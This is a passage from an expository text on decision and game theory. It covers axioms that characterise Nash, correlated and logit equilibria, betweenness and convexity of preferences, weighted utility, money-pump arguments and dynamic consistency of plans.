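Suppose the rule accepts the profile in which the first player always plays B. T has a higher expected payoff, 2 compared with 1, but it doesn't dominate B because its payoff against R is lower. The second player plays L and R equally often, so the rule also accepts this profile in the game with those labels swapped and, by scenario consistency, in the average of the two games. In the average game, T's payoff is 2 and B's is 1 whatever the second player does. T is therefore dominant, but the first player never plays it, which violates the axiom.

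When the probabilities are unequal, the proof relies on a lemma about replacing actions with weighted averages of actions. Suppose a player has three actions, x, y and z, and plays each with probability 1/3. We split each action into two clones with probability 1/6 each. We leave one clone of x and one of y unchanged, and average the game over every labelling of the other four clones (one of x, one of y and two of z). These four actions now have identical payoffs, equal to a quarter of x's payoff plus a quarter of y's plus half of z's. We then delete three of them, and the remaining one takes their combined probability of 2/3. The axioms therefore let us add multiples of actions together, as one adds rows of a matrix, while keeping track of the probabilities.

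The general proof begins with an accepted profile in which some player could do better by switching to an action s. The lemma gives every player a new action that is worth almost the same as their whole distribution and has almost all of their probability. Clone invariance lets us assume that s has probability zero. The lemma then replaces every other action except s with an average that puts nearly all its weight on the new action. Each of the other players' actions is now almost equivalent to that player's original distribution. Since s does better against the original distributions, it now does better against every action the other players have, so it is dominant despite having probability zero. The new actions match the original distributions only approximately because the lemma uses whole numbers of clones and some probabilities are irrational.

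The axioms also force the rule to accept every Nash equilibrium. Brandl and Brandt show that any game with a given equilibrium is an average of games in which that equilibrium is the only one, apart from clones. The rule must accept something in each of those games, and by the first half of the theorem it can accept only equilibria. Scenario consistency then requires it to accept the equilibrium in the original game.

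Their earlier theorem, from 2019, covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, the equilibrium strategies are those that give a player the best worst case. This is compatible with the finding that Wald's rule changes its choice when a coin decides between two problems, because scenario consistency applies to games only if all the players' strategies are the same in both problems. In that example, an opponent trying to minimise the agent's payoff would pick state 1 in the first problem and state 2 in the second. Preparing for the worst case makes sense against an opponent who adapts to the payoffs, but the coin-toss objection still applies when the state of nature doesn't respond to them.

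### Rules that the axioms exclude

For each assumption, Brandl and Brandt give a rule that violates only that one.

| Assumption given up | What the players do |
|---|---|
| Clone invariance | Choose what would be best if everyone else randomised uniformly |
| Scenario consistency | Choose an action with the highest possible payoff |
| Dominance | Maximise the sum of everyone's payoffs |
| At least one accepted profile in every game | Play only equilibria without randomising, except among clones |

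The rule in the first row fails because cloning an opponent's action makes that action count twice. Players who maximise the total payoff may avoid a dominant action if it lowers the others' total payoff by more than it raises their own.

Many game theorists use rationalisability, a more permissive standard than Nash equilibrium. A strategy is rationalisable if it is a best reply to some belief about the others, assuming that everyone's rationality is common knowledge. Brandl and Brandt use three games to show that this standard violates scenario consistency. In each game, the second player's payoffs are again all zero.

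| First player's action | Game 1: L, R | Game 2: L, R | Average: L, R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Bottom | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Bottom is rationalisable in game 1, because the first player may expect L, and in game 2, because she may expect R. But it isn't rationalisable in the average of the two games, where Top is better whatever the second player does. She can justify Bottom in both games only by changing her belief between them. In a Nash equilibrium, her strategy has to be a best reply to the second player's actual strategy. Bottom meets this condition in game 1 only if the second player plays L with probability at least 2/3, and in game 2 only if that probability is at most 1/3. So no profile with Bottom is an equilibrium in both games.

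The axioms also exclude every refinement, that is, any rule that accepts only some Nash equilibria. One standard refinement requires a strategy to remain a best reply when the other players occasionally make small mistakes. This refinement violates the axioms for a similar reason, because a player can justify an action by expecting one kind of mistake in the first game and another kind in the second.

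Another refinement, strong equilibrium, shows a drawback of scenario consistency. In a strong equilibrium, no group of players can all benefit by changing their actions together. Suppose two players face one of two games. In both games, each player receives 1 if both play B and nothing if their actions differ. If both play T, the first player receives 4 and the second nothing in one game, and the payoffs are reversed in the other. The players would not both agree to move from B to T in either game. But if a fair coin decides which game they face, moving to T gives each of them an expected payoff of 2. Players who can make agreements then have a good reason to move to T, yet scenario consistency requires the rule to keep accepting B. The requirement is therefore easier to defend for players who act separately than for players who can coordinate.

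### When the axioms hold only approximately

Real agents might follow the axioms only roughly, so Brandl and Brandt weaken each one by a small margin δ. Cloning may change other probabilities by up to δ, and a coin toss between games may shift the accepted profile by up to δ. A player may still use an action that other actions beat by at least δ in every case, but with probability at most one half.

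They prove that for any ε above zero, however small, there is a single δ such that every rule that meets these weaker conditions accepts only ε-equilibria, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The theorem assumes that labels don't matter at all, and it is an open question whether this assumption could also be relaxed to hold only approximately. The theorem also requires payoffs on a fixed scale from 0 to 1, because without a limit on payoffs, a small probability of a bad action could reduce a player's expected payoff by an arbitrarily large amount.

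The theorem allows, for example, an agent who ignores payoff differences of up to some small ε. She satisfies clone invariance and scenario consistency exactly, and violates the original dominance axiom only when the best action is better by ε or less. She never loses much, but her choice probabilities may be very different from those of someone who always maximises. In games, for instance, an ε-equilibrium may be far from every exact equilibrium.

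### Recommendations that carry information

So far, the players have randomised independently. In *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, Brandl (2026) extends the approach to players whose choices are linked by a device, such as a traffic light, that privately recommends an action to each of them. In a correlated equilibrium, each player does best by following the recommendation, given what it reveals about the others' recommendations.

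Clones then become more complicated, because two actions with identical payoffs can carry different information. In one of Brandl's examples, the first player receives 1 for playing Top against L or Bottom against R, and nothing otherwise. The device always recommends Top, and recommends L and R to the second player equally often. Top and Bottom are then equally good, so the first player may as well follow. Now add a clone of Top and divide Top's probability like this:

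| Recommendation to the first player | With L | With R |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Clone of Top | 0 | 1/3 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 |

If she is told to play the clone, she can infer that the second player has been told to play R, so she would do better to play Bottom. Clone invariance in its original form would still require her to play the clone. Brandl therefore considers two versions. The weaker version requires probability to be divided between the clones in the same ratio whatever the others are told to play, so that each clone conveys the same information. The stronger version allows any division.

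With the weaker version, correlated equilibrium is the only concept that satisfies scenario consistency, never recommends a dominated action, and meets three further conditions. Every game must have at least one accepted device. The set of accepted devices must vary continuously with the payoffs, meaning that limits of accepted devices are also accepted. The set must also be convex, so that any mixture of two accepted devices is accepted.

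Nash equilibrium satisfies all the conditions that correlated equilibrium does except convexity. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing, and each wants to go only if the other stops. In one Nash equilibrium the first goes and the second stops, and in another they do the reverse. A traffic light that picks one of these at random is a mixture of the two. The drivers can't reproduce it by randomising independently, because they would sometimes both go, so the set of Nash equilibria isn't convex.

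Brandl defends convexity as another form of the sure-thing principle. If a player would follow a recommendation under either of two beliefs about the others, she should also follow it when she doesn't know which belief is right. This is reasonable if a mediator can secretly toss a coin to choose the device. Without a mediator, the players have less reason to accept it. Brandl leaves open whether Nash and correlated equilibrium are the only concepts that satisfy the remaining conditions.

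The stronger version of clone invariance leads to coarse correlated equilibrium. In this concept, always following the device has to be at least as good for each player as committing to any single action before seeing a recommendation. The characterisation also needs the weaker dominance axiom, because a coarse correlated equilibrium can recommend dominated actions. Suppose the first player has three actions with these payoffs:

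| Action | Against L | Against R | Probability of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 0 | 1/2, always with L |
| y | 2 | 2 | 1/2, with L and R equally likely |
| z | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Following the device gives her 3 on average. Committing to x or z also gives her 3, and committing to y gives her 2, so she has no reason to commit to a single action. Yet whenever the device recommends y, she would be better off with z, so she won't follow it if she can respond to what she learns. No concept satisfies both the stronger clone invariance and the ban on dominated recommendations together with the other conditions. The choice between the two theorems therefore depends on whether players have to decide before or after they receive their information.

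### Treating unrelated games separately

In *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026) combine two games by having the players play both at once and add up the payoffs, rather than face one of the two by chance. An example is playing poker and rock-paper-scissors on the same evening. The bracketing axiom is that if one profile is acceptable in the first game and another in the second, then playing the two independently is acceptable in the combined game. Other ways of playing the combined game may be acceptable too.

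Sandomirskiy and colleagues also assume that a player never gives a higher probability to an action with a lower expected payoff, and that the rule treats all players alike. Together, the axioms imply that the rule accepts either only Nash equilibria or only logit equilibria. In a logit equilibrium, each player chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(λm), where m is the action's expected payoff and λ is a constant. If λ is 1 and a player has two actions, the one with the higher expected payoff has a probability of about 73% when the difference is 1, and about 88% when it is 2.

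The two cases depend on what a player does when one action pays 1 and another pays nothing. Suppose she never takes the worse action, but in some other game she sometimes makes a mistake by taking an action that pays 0.1 less than the best one. Now suppose she plays eleven copies of that game together with the choice between 1 and nothing. By bracketing, she sometimes makes the mistake in all eleven copies and takes the 1. She never combines eleven correct choices with taking nothing, although this would pay 0.1 more overall. She is therefore more likely to choose the combination with the lower expected payoff, which the axioms forbid.

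If she sometimes takes the worse action, the axioms imply that combinations with equal expected payoffs are equally likely. Suppose she chooses between x and 0, between y and 0, and between x + y and 0, all at the same time. Taking x and y but not x + y pays the same as taking only x + y, so the two combinations have the same probability. The odds of taking x + y therefore equal the odds of taking x times the odds of taking y, and only the exponential formula has this property for every x and y.

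A logit player satisfies Brandl and Brandt's scenario consistency and dominance axioms, and violates only clone invariance. If we add a clone of the better action in the example with λ equal to 1, the chance that she takes the better action, in either copy, rises from 73% to about 84%. This is natural for someone who makes random errors, since she now has two ways to choose correctly. Brandl and Brandt's theorem therefore relies heavily on clone invariance, because without it scenario consistency allows systematic random error.

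Brandl states that, when players randomise independently, scenario consistency and clone invariance imply bracketing. Sandomirskiy and colleagues give a counterexample, the agent who ignores losses of up to ε. She may give up ε in each of two games, but she wouldn't accept the total loss of 2ε in the combined game. The counterexample is correct, so bracketing follows only once we add the dominance axiom.

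Bracketing also gives less support to expected utility than scenario consistency does. Suppose we require only that if one action is at least as likely as another to pay more than any given amount, the player is at least as likely to choose it. Bracketing then allows players who score each action by a weighted average of its worst, best and mean payoffs, and choose higher-scoring actions more often. In the earlier game with T and B, a player who puts a weight of 60% on the worst payoff and 40% on the mean gives T a score of 0.8 and B a score of 1. She therefore favours B, and does so again when L and R swap labels. But she favours T in the average of the two games, where T pays 2 for certain, and scenario consistency rules out this switch.

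Sandomirskiy and colleagues recover expected payoffs from bracketing by adding the game version of Milnor's column linearity. Under this condition, a player's choice doesn't change when the payoffs of all her actions rise by the same amount, which can depend only on what the others do. Suppose one action pays 1 or −1 with equal probability and another always pays 0. Adding 1 to both actions in the case where the first pays −1 turns them into two even gambles between 0 and 1. The player now has no reason to prefer either, so she can't have been averse to the risk in the original choice.

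*A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium* (Crescenzi, 2026) characterises Nash equilibrium without expected payoffs. It keeps the players' preferences fixed and varies the strategies available to them. A profile of dominant strategies must be acceptable, and removing dominated strategies must change nothing. A profile acceptable in one game must remain acceptable when other strategies are removed, and a profile acceptable in two smaller games must be acceptable in the game that merges their strategies. Only Nash equilibrium satisfies these axioms. The players' preferences must be complete and transitive, but they needn't have an expected-utility representation, even when the strategies are randomised. In Brandl and Brandt's theorem, expected payoffs come from averaging games, a step that Crescenzi's axioms don't require.

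## The view that consistency supports only convexity

Most of the arguments so far reach expected utility by requiring that a comparison between two lotteries stay the same when chance may replace both with a third. More modest conditions involve only the two lotteries and a mixture of them. Several economists argue that weaker demands for consistency support only conditions of this kind. These conditions are all called "convexity", but they aren't equivalent.

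### Conditions on mixtures

Preferences are quasi-concave if a mixture of two lotteries is never worse than both of them, and quasi-convex if it is never better than both. Betweenness is stricter. If the agent prefers p to q, she must rank every mixture of the two strictly between them, and if she is indifferent between p and q, she must also be indifferent between every mixture and either lottery.

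In the triangle of lotteries over three outcomes, an indifference curve under quasi-concave preferences may get steeper as it rises but never flatter, so every lottery on the segment joining two of its points is at least as good as those two. Under quasi-convex preferences, the curve may get flatter but never steeper. Under betweenness, every curve is a straight line. The lines can't cross inside the triangle, but they can have different slopes, whereas independence makes them parallel.

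In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, Dekel (1986) describes betweenness as the weakest condition that makes preferences both quasi-concave and quasi-convex. Preferences with both properties satisfy betweenness if they are continuous and always favour shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

Under Milnor's convexity axiom, a coin toss between two equally good actions is no worse than either. The axiom is a form of quasi-concavity for agents who don't know the probabilities of the states. It allows the toss to be strictly better than both actions, which betweenness forbids. Wald's worst-payoff rule ranks the toss strictly higher when it is a hedge. In the same cases, a rule that ranks actions only by their best payoff can put the toss below both, which violates the axiom.

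Two axioms in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book together require a mixture of a better lottery and a worse one to rank strictly between them. Although these axioms look like only half of betweenness, they lead to expected utility because the book's notation already assumes a form of independence, which betweenness doesn't include.

An agent can have a good reason to dislike mixtures. Suppose someone will win either a beach holiday or a skiing holiday, and must buy her equipment before she learns which. Either holiday has a utility of 1 with the right equipment and 0.4 with the wrong equipment. If she knows which she will win, her expected utility is 1, but if a coin decides, it is 0.7 whatever she buys. Her preferences over lotteries are therefore quasi-convex and violate betweenness, although she maximises expected utility throughout. Dekel notes that decisions of this kind always lead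 to quasi-convex preferences. For each possible purchase, expected utility is linear in the probabilities, and the maximum of several linear functions is never greater at a mixture than at both of the lotteries being mixed.

### An agent with weighted utilities

Independence implies betweenness, as we saw when deriving the straight indifference curves. Weighted utility theory, which Chew Soo Hong and Kenneth MacCrimmon introduced in 1979, shows that the reverse is false. Each outcome x has a utility u(x) and a positive weight w(x), and the value of a lottery p is

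V(p) = Σ p(x)w(x)u(x) / Σ p(x)w(x).

If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. Suppose instead that an agent has these utilities and weights:

| Outcome | Utility | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| $3,000 | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| $4,000 | 1 | 1 |

She values A, the sure $3,000, at 0.85 and B, the 80% chance of $4,000, at 0.80. For C, the 25% chance of $3,000, the formula gives (0.25 × 0.8 × 0.85) / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8), which is about 0.179. For D, the 20% chance of $4,000, it gives 0.20. She therefore prefers A to B and D to C, the common-ratio pattern that violates independence.

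To see that she satisfies betweenness, write W(p) for the average weight Σ p(x)w(x). The value of a mixture is then

V(αp + (1−α)q) = [αW(p)V(p) + (1−α)W(q)V(q)] / [αW(p) + (1−α)W(q)].

This is a weighted average of V(p) and V(q), so it always lies between them. But a lottery's share in the average depends on its own weight. The average weight is 0.8 for A and 1 for B. In a mixture that gives a one-in-four chance of A and otherwise nothing, A's share is only 21%. If B replaces A, its share is 25%. A's value is only slightly higher than B's, so the mixture with B has the higher value.

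Her indifference lines fan out, as the common-ratio choices require. The line through $0 for sure has a slope of about 2.1, and the line through $4,000 for sure has a slope of about 7.3. If we extend the lines, they all meet at one point below and to the left of the triangle.

The common meeting point is specific to weighted utility. This agent is indifferent between $3,000 for sure and an 85% chance of $4,000. If we mix the sure $3,000 evenly with any third lottery r, she is indifferent between the result and a mixture that gives the 85% gamble with probability 4/9 and r otherwise. This probability is the same for every r, but independence would require it to be ½.

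Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, gives an example that violates even this weaker rule. Suppose someone is indifferent between the two options in each row:

| One option | The other option |
|---|---|
| No change | 50% chance of winning $2,000, 50% chance of losing $1,000 |
| 50% chance of winning $2,000, otherwise no change | 80% chance of winning $2,000, 20% chance of losing $1,000 |
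| 50% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise no change | 30% chance of winning $2,000, 70% chance of losing $1,000 |

The second row mixes "no change" evenly with a sure win, and the third mixes it evenly with a sure loss. The gamble from the first row must have a probability of 0.4 to match the first mixture and 0.6 to match the second, so no single probability works for both. Fishburn considers these preferences not unreasonable. Betweenness allows them because it doesn't restrict how the slope changes from one line to the next.

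### From betweenness to independence

Independence follows from betweenness, continuity and the substitution condition that Israel Herstein and John Milnor proposed in 1953. This condition requires that an agent who is indifferent between p and q also be indifferent between an even mixture of p and r and an even mixture of q and r, for every r. The agent with weighted utilities violates it. She is indifferent between $3,000 for sure and an 85% chance of $4,000, but when each is mixed evenly with $0, she prefers the second mixture, which she values at about 0.425, to the first, which she values at about 0.378.

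Two lotteries that are equally good on their own may no longer be equally good once the same risk of getting nothing is added to both. The added risk makes the sure $3,000 uncertain, but the 85% gamble was uncertain already. This is a reason to doubt the condition, even though it seems natural that swapping one thing for an equally good one shouldn't matter.

Fishburn shows that the condition is also strong enough to produce the ordering. Fishburn's own convexity axiom, designed for preferences that may be intransitive, concerns a lottery p and mixtures of two others. If p is better than one of them and at least as good as the other, it is better than every mixture that gives both some probability. If p is worse than one and no better than the other, it is worse than every such mixture. If p is indifferent to both, it is indifferent to every mixture of them. Fishburn's continuity axiom adds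 that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Suppose an agent who satisfies these axioms and the substitution condition is indifferent between p and q, and between q and r, but prefers p to r. Let m be the even mixture of q and r.

1. By substitution, r is as good as m, because mixing r evenly with itself gives r.
2. By convexity, p is better than m, because p is as good as q and better than r.
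3. By convexity again, the even mixture of p and r is better than m, because p is better than m and r is as good.
4. By substitution, the even mixture of p and r is exactly as good as m, which contradicts the previous step.

So indifference is transitive, and Fishburn shows that strict preference must then be transitive too. The agent maximises expected utility, although none of the axioms explicitly requires transitivity.

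Without substitution, Fishburn's convexity axiom allows cycles. Fishburn measures how strongly an agent favours lottery p over lottery q with a function φ(p, q). The function is positive when she prefers p, changes sign when p and q are swapped, and is linear in each lottery's probabilities. Such a function exists exactly when preferences satisfy the continuity, convexity and symmetry axioms. The symmetry axiom applies when p is better than both q and r, q is better than r, and q is as good as an even mixture of p and r. It requires that swapping p and r preserve every indifference among mixtures of the three.

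For example, an employee might prefer a 90% chance of a 6% pay rise to a 72% chance of an 8% rise, and the 72% chance to a 61% chance of a 10% rise, but prefer the 61% chance to the 90% chance. Fishburn gives values of φ for which all three preferences hold. With these values, the indifference lines in the triangle with the three lotteries at its corners all cross at one interior point, a mixture of about 13% of the first lottery, 41% of the second and 46% of the third. The employee is indifferent between this mixture and everything else in the triangle, so if she can randomise, she can choose the mixture and prefer none of the alternatives to it. But she has to keep to the result, because whichever lottery she gets, she would prefer one of the others.

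### Making book against oneself

Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, asks which preferences a trader can exploit. The trader knows the agent's preferences and can present any risk in stages, and at each stage he can offer to replace the remaining risk. The agent accepts every offer she considers at least as good as what she has, without anticipating later offers. The trader exploits her if she ends up with a lottery that is dominated by the one she started with, meaning that her original lottery gives at least as high a chance of exceeding any given amount, and a higher chance for some amount.

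Suppose lotteries p and q are each worth $100 to her, but a coin toss between them is worth $110. If she starts with $110 for sure, the trader can proceed like this:

1. He offers her the coin toss in exchange for her $110, and she accepts.
2. The coin lands and gives her p or q. He offers her $100 for it, and she accepts.

She has lost $10 for certain. Green proves that the trader can do something similar to any agent whose preferences are not quasi-convex.

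Conversely, if her preferences are quasi-convex and she starts with a sure amount, he can never leave her with a dominated lottery. When a lottery splits into branches, the branches can't all be worse than the whole. If her preferences are also continuous and she always prefers more money, then whenever one branch is worse, another is strictly better. She accepts only replacements that are at least as good, so any trades that might leave her with less than she started with also give her some chance of ending up with more.

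This protects the agent with weighted utilities from dominated results, but she can still end up worse off by her own ranking. Suppose she starts with the sure sum she considers as good as C. The trader offers a draw that gives her a one-in-four chance of getting an 85% chance of $4,000, with a small fee if the draw fails. Without the fee, she values this at 0.2125, compared with 0.179 for C, so she accepts. If the draw succeeds, he offers her $3,000 for the gamble, which she considers equally good. The trades leave her with C, minus a fee if the draw fails, and she ranks this below the sure sum. The result isn't dominated, because she might win $3,000. Green acknowledges that trades can make an agent worse off in this way.

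If she starts with C itself, the same trades harm her more, because they return her to C except that she pays a fee when she loses. Green proves that any violation of independence makes such an exchange possible from some risky starting position, provided the trader can observe how the original risk turns out. The trader needs this information to make the new gamble succeed or fail together with the old one.

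Green concludes that the argument strongly supports quasi-convexity but gives only qualified support to independence, because an agent might never hold the particular risks that a trader could exploit. This qualification seems minor, because anyone with a house or a job already holds risky wealth.

Dekel, citing an earlier version of Green's paper, states that quasi-convexity is necessary and sufficient for dynamic consistency. That is true only for agents who start with a sure amount. Green's argument also supports only quasi-convexity, which is half of betweenness. Dekel points out that economists need the other half, quasi-concavity, to guarantee that games have a Nash equilibrium, and that quasi-concavity and risk aversion together make demand for assets vary continuously. These are reasons for a theorist to want the condition, but violating it does not by itself make an agent inconsistent.

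### Weaker demands on choice in stages

Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, derive both halves from how an agent behaves in decision trees. They assume that in every tree she follows the plans whose final probabilities rank highest in a single ordering, which is continuous and favours better outcomes. If they added separability, she would have to maximise expected utility, as in Hammond's theorem. They replace it with any one of three weaker demands:

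- Suppose p is one of the best lotteries available at the start. If a later decision node still offers p, and offers nothing else that wasn't available at the start, she may take p there.
- She can combine parts of her best plans. If it is best to drive in rain and cycle in sunshine, and equally good to take the bus in rain and walk in sunshine, then driving in rain and walking in sunshine is also best.
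- In each tree she maximises the expected value of some utility function, which may differ from tree to tree.

Gul and Lantto prove that each of these demands is equivalent to betweenness. The first is a reply to Machina's argument that a past risk can affect what an agent should do now. In the cases this demand covers, the agent has no reason for disappointment, because the best lottery is still available, and no reason for elation, because she has no new options.

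To see how it leads to betweenness, suppose first that p and q are equally good but a coin toss between them is worse. The agent can either take p immediately or toss a coin that leads to q on heads and to a choice between p and q on tails. Both p and q are best at the start, so if she reaches the choice, she may take p. But the plan to toss the coin and then take p is a coin toss between p and q, so that toss must be as good as p, which contradicts the supposition.

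Now suppose that an even coin toss between p and q is better than p, q and every other mixture of them, and that the later choice is between p and a second even toss between p and q. Her best plan is to go on and take p, since this gives her the even toss overall. But when she reaches the later choice, she may take the second toss instead, because an even toss was the best lottery available at the start. She would then have a 25% chance of p and a 75% chance of q overall, which is worse than the even toss.

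The common-ratio chooser can meet the first demand. Before the draw that might lead to a choice between A and B, the available lotteries are C and D. After a successful draw, she can have A or B. Neither was available before, so the demand doesn't apply and she may keep to her plan to take B.

### A different utility function for each indifference line

Dekel's representation explains why the third demand fits betweenness. Take one of the agent's indifference lines and draw lines parallel to it across the triangle. These are the indifference lines of some expected-utility maximiser, who agrees with the agent about the original line. Doing this for every line gives a utility function u(x, v) for each level of value v, where v is the chance of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, that is as good as the lotteries on that line. The value of a lottery p is then the number v that satisfies

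Σ p(x)u(x, v) = v.

Dekel proves that such a representation exists exactly when preferences satisfy betweenness together with ordering, continuity and monotonicity conditions. If u(x, v) is concave in money at every v, the agent is risk-averse, as in expected utility theory.

For the agent with weighted utilities, winning nothing always has a utility of 0, winning $4,000 always has a utility of 1, and winning $3,000 has a utility of 0.68 + 0.2v. When v is A's value, the utility of $3,000 is 0.85, so the agent prefers A to B. When v is D's value, the utility of $3,000 is 0.72, so C is worth only 0.18 and the agent prefers D.

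Gul and Lantto point out that, although v appears on both sides of the equation, an agent can compare two lotteries without solving it, because any v between the lotteries' values ranks them correctly. They also describe a search for the best lottery. It compares every lottery with a sure sum halfway along the range of possible prizes. If any are at least as good as that sum, the search keeps only those and repeats the step on the upper half of the range. Otherwise it keeps them all and repeats the step on the lower half. With prizes from $0 to $4,000, ten steps leave only lotteries worth within about $4 of the best. For some betweenness theories, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An Explicit Representation for Disappointment Aversion and Other Betweenness Preferences*, give a formula that avoids the equation.

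### Wanting to toss the coin again

Under betweenness, an agent cannot prefer a coin toss between two lotteries to each of the lotteries themselves. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, describe the problem with such a preference. Once the coin has landed, the agent holds one of the lotteries and would rather toss again. If she also prefers one lottery to the other, she would never willingly accept the worse one, so she can't carry out the toss she wanted unless something binds her to the result.

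Quasi-convexity removes the problem for an agent who applies the same preferences before and after the toss. If a coin toss is at least as good as every other available option, quasi-convexity implies that its two results are equally good, so she gains nothing by tossing again. Dekel and colleagues use this to show that players with quasi-convex preferences are willing to carry out a randomised equilibrium strategy.

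A mother with one treat and two children may have a reason to prefer a coin toss to giving the treat to either child outright. Gul and Lantto acknowledge that cases like this violate even their weakened form of separability, but they see them as matters of fairness, perhaps less relevant to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. The mother can say that once the coin has landed, both children have had their chance, so she has no reason to toss again. Scott Garrabrant also defends agents who prefer to randomise. Like the common-ratio chooser, the mother lets a past risk affect what she does now. So the argument for betweenness also assumes that some past risks don't matter, though in fewer cases than the argument for independence does.

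Betweenness doesn't accurately describe behaviour either. In *Violations of the betweenness axiom and nonlinearity in probability*, Camerer and Ho report widespread violations in experiments, although the violations are less systematic when people see the mixture as a two-stage lottery.

### The further demand in decision trees

In decision trees, full separability is the added condition that leads from betweenness to independence. It applies even if an earlier chance event has changed what the agent can get. Gul and Lantto's reason for the weaker demand doesn't support full separability, because it relies on the agent's situation being unchanged. In the draw, the agent who reaches the choice between A and B has better options than she had at the start.

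Defenders of independence need another reason. Samuelson argued that only one branch of a lottery ever happens, but this doesn't persuade the common-ratio chooser. Green's trades give her a practical reason to change her preferences, but only if she drops her plan. If she planned to keep the 85% chance of $4,000 after a successful draw, she can turn down the trader's $3,000 and still have the lottery she preferred to C.

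So the trades count most against someone who chooses afresh at every stage. She has little use for betweenness as an alternative to expected utility, because *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) finds that betweenness models allow departures from expected utility in at most one stage of a decision tree. Someone who always keeps to her plans doesn't need betweenness. As Dekel and colleagues note, Machina's approach makes later preferences depend on the risks already borne, and dynamic consistency then places no restriction on how she ranks lotteries. Betweenness best suits an agent between these two, who lets past risks affect her choice only when they have changed what she can get.

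## The view that a plan should be kept

*Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* sets out a familiar practical case for expected utility in two steps. Someone who doesn't maximise expected utility violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and anyone who violates one will make sequences of choices that are certain to leave her worse off than she could have been. The second step depends on how she makes her later choices. If she carries out the plan she ranked best at the start, she can violate the independence axiom and still avoid the loss. Two versions of this defence appeared around 1990. Machina argued that a risk the agent has already borne can properly affect what she chooses next. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that adopting a plan can settle what she does later.

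### Risks already borne

In 1968 Howard Raiffa challenged the Allais choices with an example that Lotito works through in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. A person draws from an urn of 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball gives her a fixed prize Q. A white ball lets her choose between $1 million for sure and a gamble with ten chances in eleven of $5 million. Before drawing, she announces which she will take if the ball is white. Raiffa asked whether her choice after drawing a white ball should depend on what Q was, and whether it should differ from her announcement. Someone who answers no to both must announce the same thing whatever Q is. But a person with the Allais preferences wants to announce the sure million if Q is $1 million, and the gamble if Q is nothing.

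Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends an agent who answers yes to the first question and no to the second. On this view, as Lotito explains, a past risk is gone, like something consumed, but still relevant. At a decision node, the agent puts the risks she has borne back into each option, with their original probabilities, and applies her original ranking to the result. The plan that ranked highest at the start therefore still ranks highest.

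We can apply this rule to the earlier agent with weighted utilities. She prefers a sure $3,000 (A) to an 80% chance of $4,000 (B), but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 (D) to a 25% chance of $3,000 (C). The table shows how she values A and B depending on how she reaches the choice between them.

| How she reached the choice | Value of taking A | Value of taking B | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.850 | 0.800 | A |
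| A 25% chance, with nothing otherwise | 0.179 | 0.200 | B |
| A 90% chance, with nothing otherwise | 0.746 | 0.720 | A |
| A 25% chance, with $4,000 otherwise | 0.968 | 0.950 | A |

The second row is the draw from earlier sections. She takes B, as she planned. If the alternative was getting nothing, she takes A instead when the chance of reaching the choice was above 75%. The last row shows that a different prize in the branch that didn't happen can also change her choice.

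Separability rules this out. Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, quotes Machina's complaint that it "is essentially a dynamic version of the very separability that non-EU maximizers reject". Under independence, whether an agent should swap one part of a lottery for another can't depend on the remaining parts, and separability extends this to parts that chance has already removed. Someone who rejects independence because she cares how the parts combine has been given no reason to accept separability.

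The charge of begging the question is only partly right. People who have no opinion about mixtures may still find separability plausible, because it concerns a moment when the other branches can no longer happen. But Machina is right that separability isn't a neutral requirement of consistency, and that an agent can carry out every plan she makes without satisfying it.

### Why the trader gets nothing

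The money pump for independence works only if the agent would swap B for A after a successful draw. Under Machina's rule, she treats the swap as a choice between C and D, so she turns it down. Because she knows this in advance, she has no reason to pay the trader $10 at the start, and she gets D for free.

She avoids such losses in any decision tree that she foresees in full, provided she ranks a plan below any other that leaves her better off in every case. Refusing every offer is one of her plans, so she would not choose a plan that left her with less than refusing would in every case.

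Machina's rule also protects her from offers she didn't foresee. Accepting one changes what she gets in the branch she is in, and she accepts only if this doesn't lower the value of her whole lottery, including the branches that didn't happen. Green's trader therefore can't harm her, because no series of trades can leave her with a lottery she ranks below the one she started with.

### Letting the plan decide

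McClennen calls his agent resolute. She ranks plans at the start and treats that ranking as decisive, even at a later node where she would otherwise choose differently. Lotito considers this substantially equivalent to Machina's model, and in the trees above the two agents make the same choices. But Machina's agent still prefers B when she reaches the node, because she still counts the risk she has borne, whereas a resolute agent may feel drawn to A and choose B anyway.

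McClennen argues that resolve benefits the agent at both times. The common-ratio chooser before and after the draw can be treated as two selves. If the later self would swap B for A, the earlier self foresees this and pays $10 at the start, so the later self ends up with B minus $10. If the later self would keep B, the earlier self refuses to pay, and the later self gets B in full. The later self would like A even more, but cannot get it when the earlier self looks ahead. Both selves are therefore better off if the later one sticks to the plan.

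The difficulty is that by the time she can swap, she has already saved the $10. Etchart-Vincent compares this problem with Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle, in which someone can win a large prize tonight by intending to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. She keeps the prize whether or not she drinks it. Tomorrow she will have no reason to drink, and if she knows that tonight, it is hard to see how she can form the intention. Jon Elster raised a related doubt. Some states of mind, such as sleep or spontaneity, are hard to bring about by trying, and resolve may be one of them.

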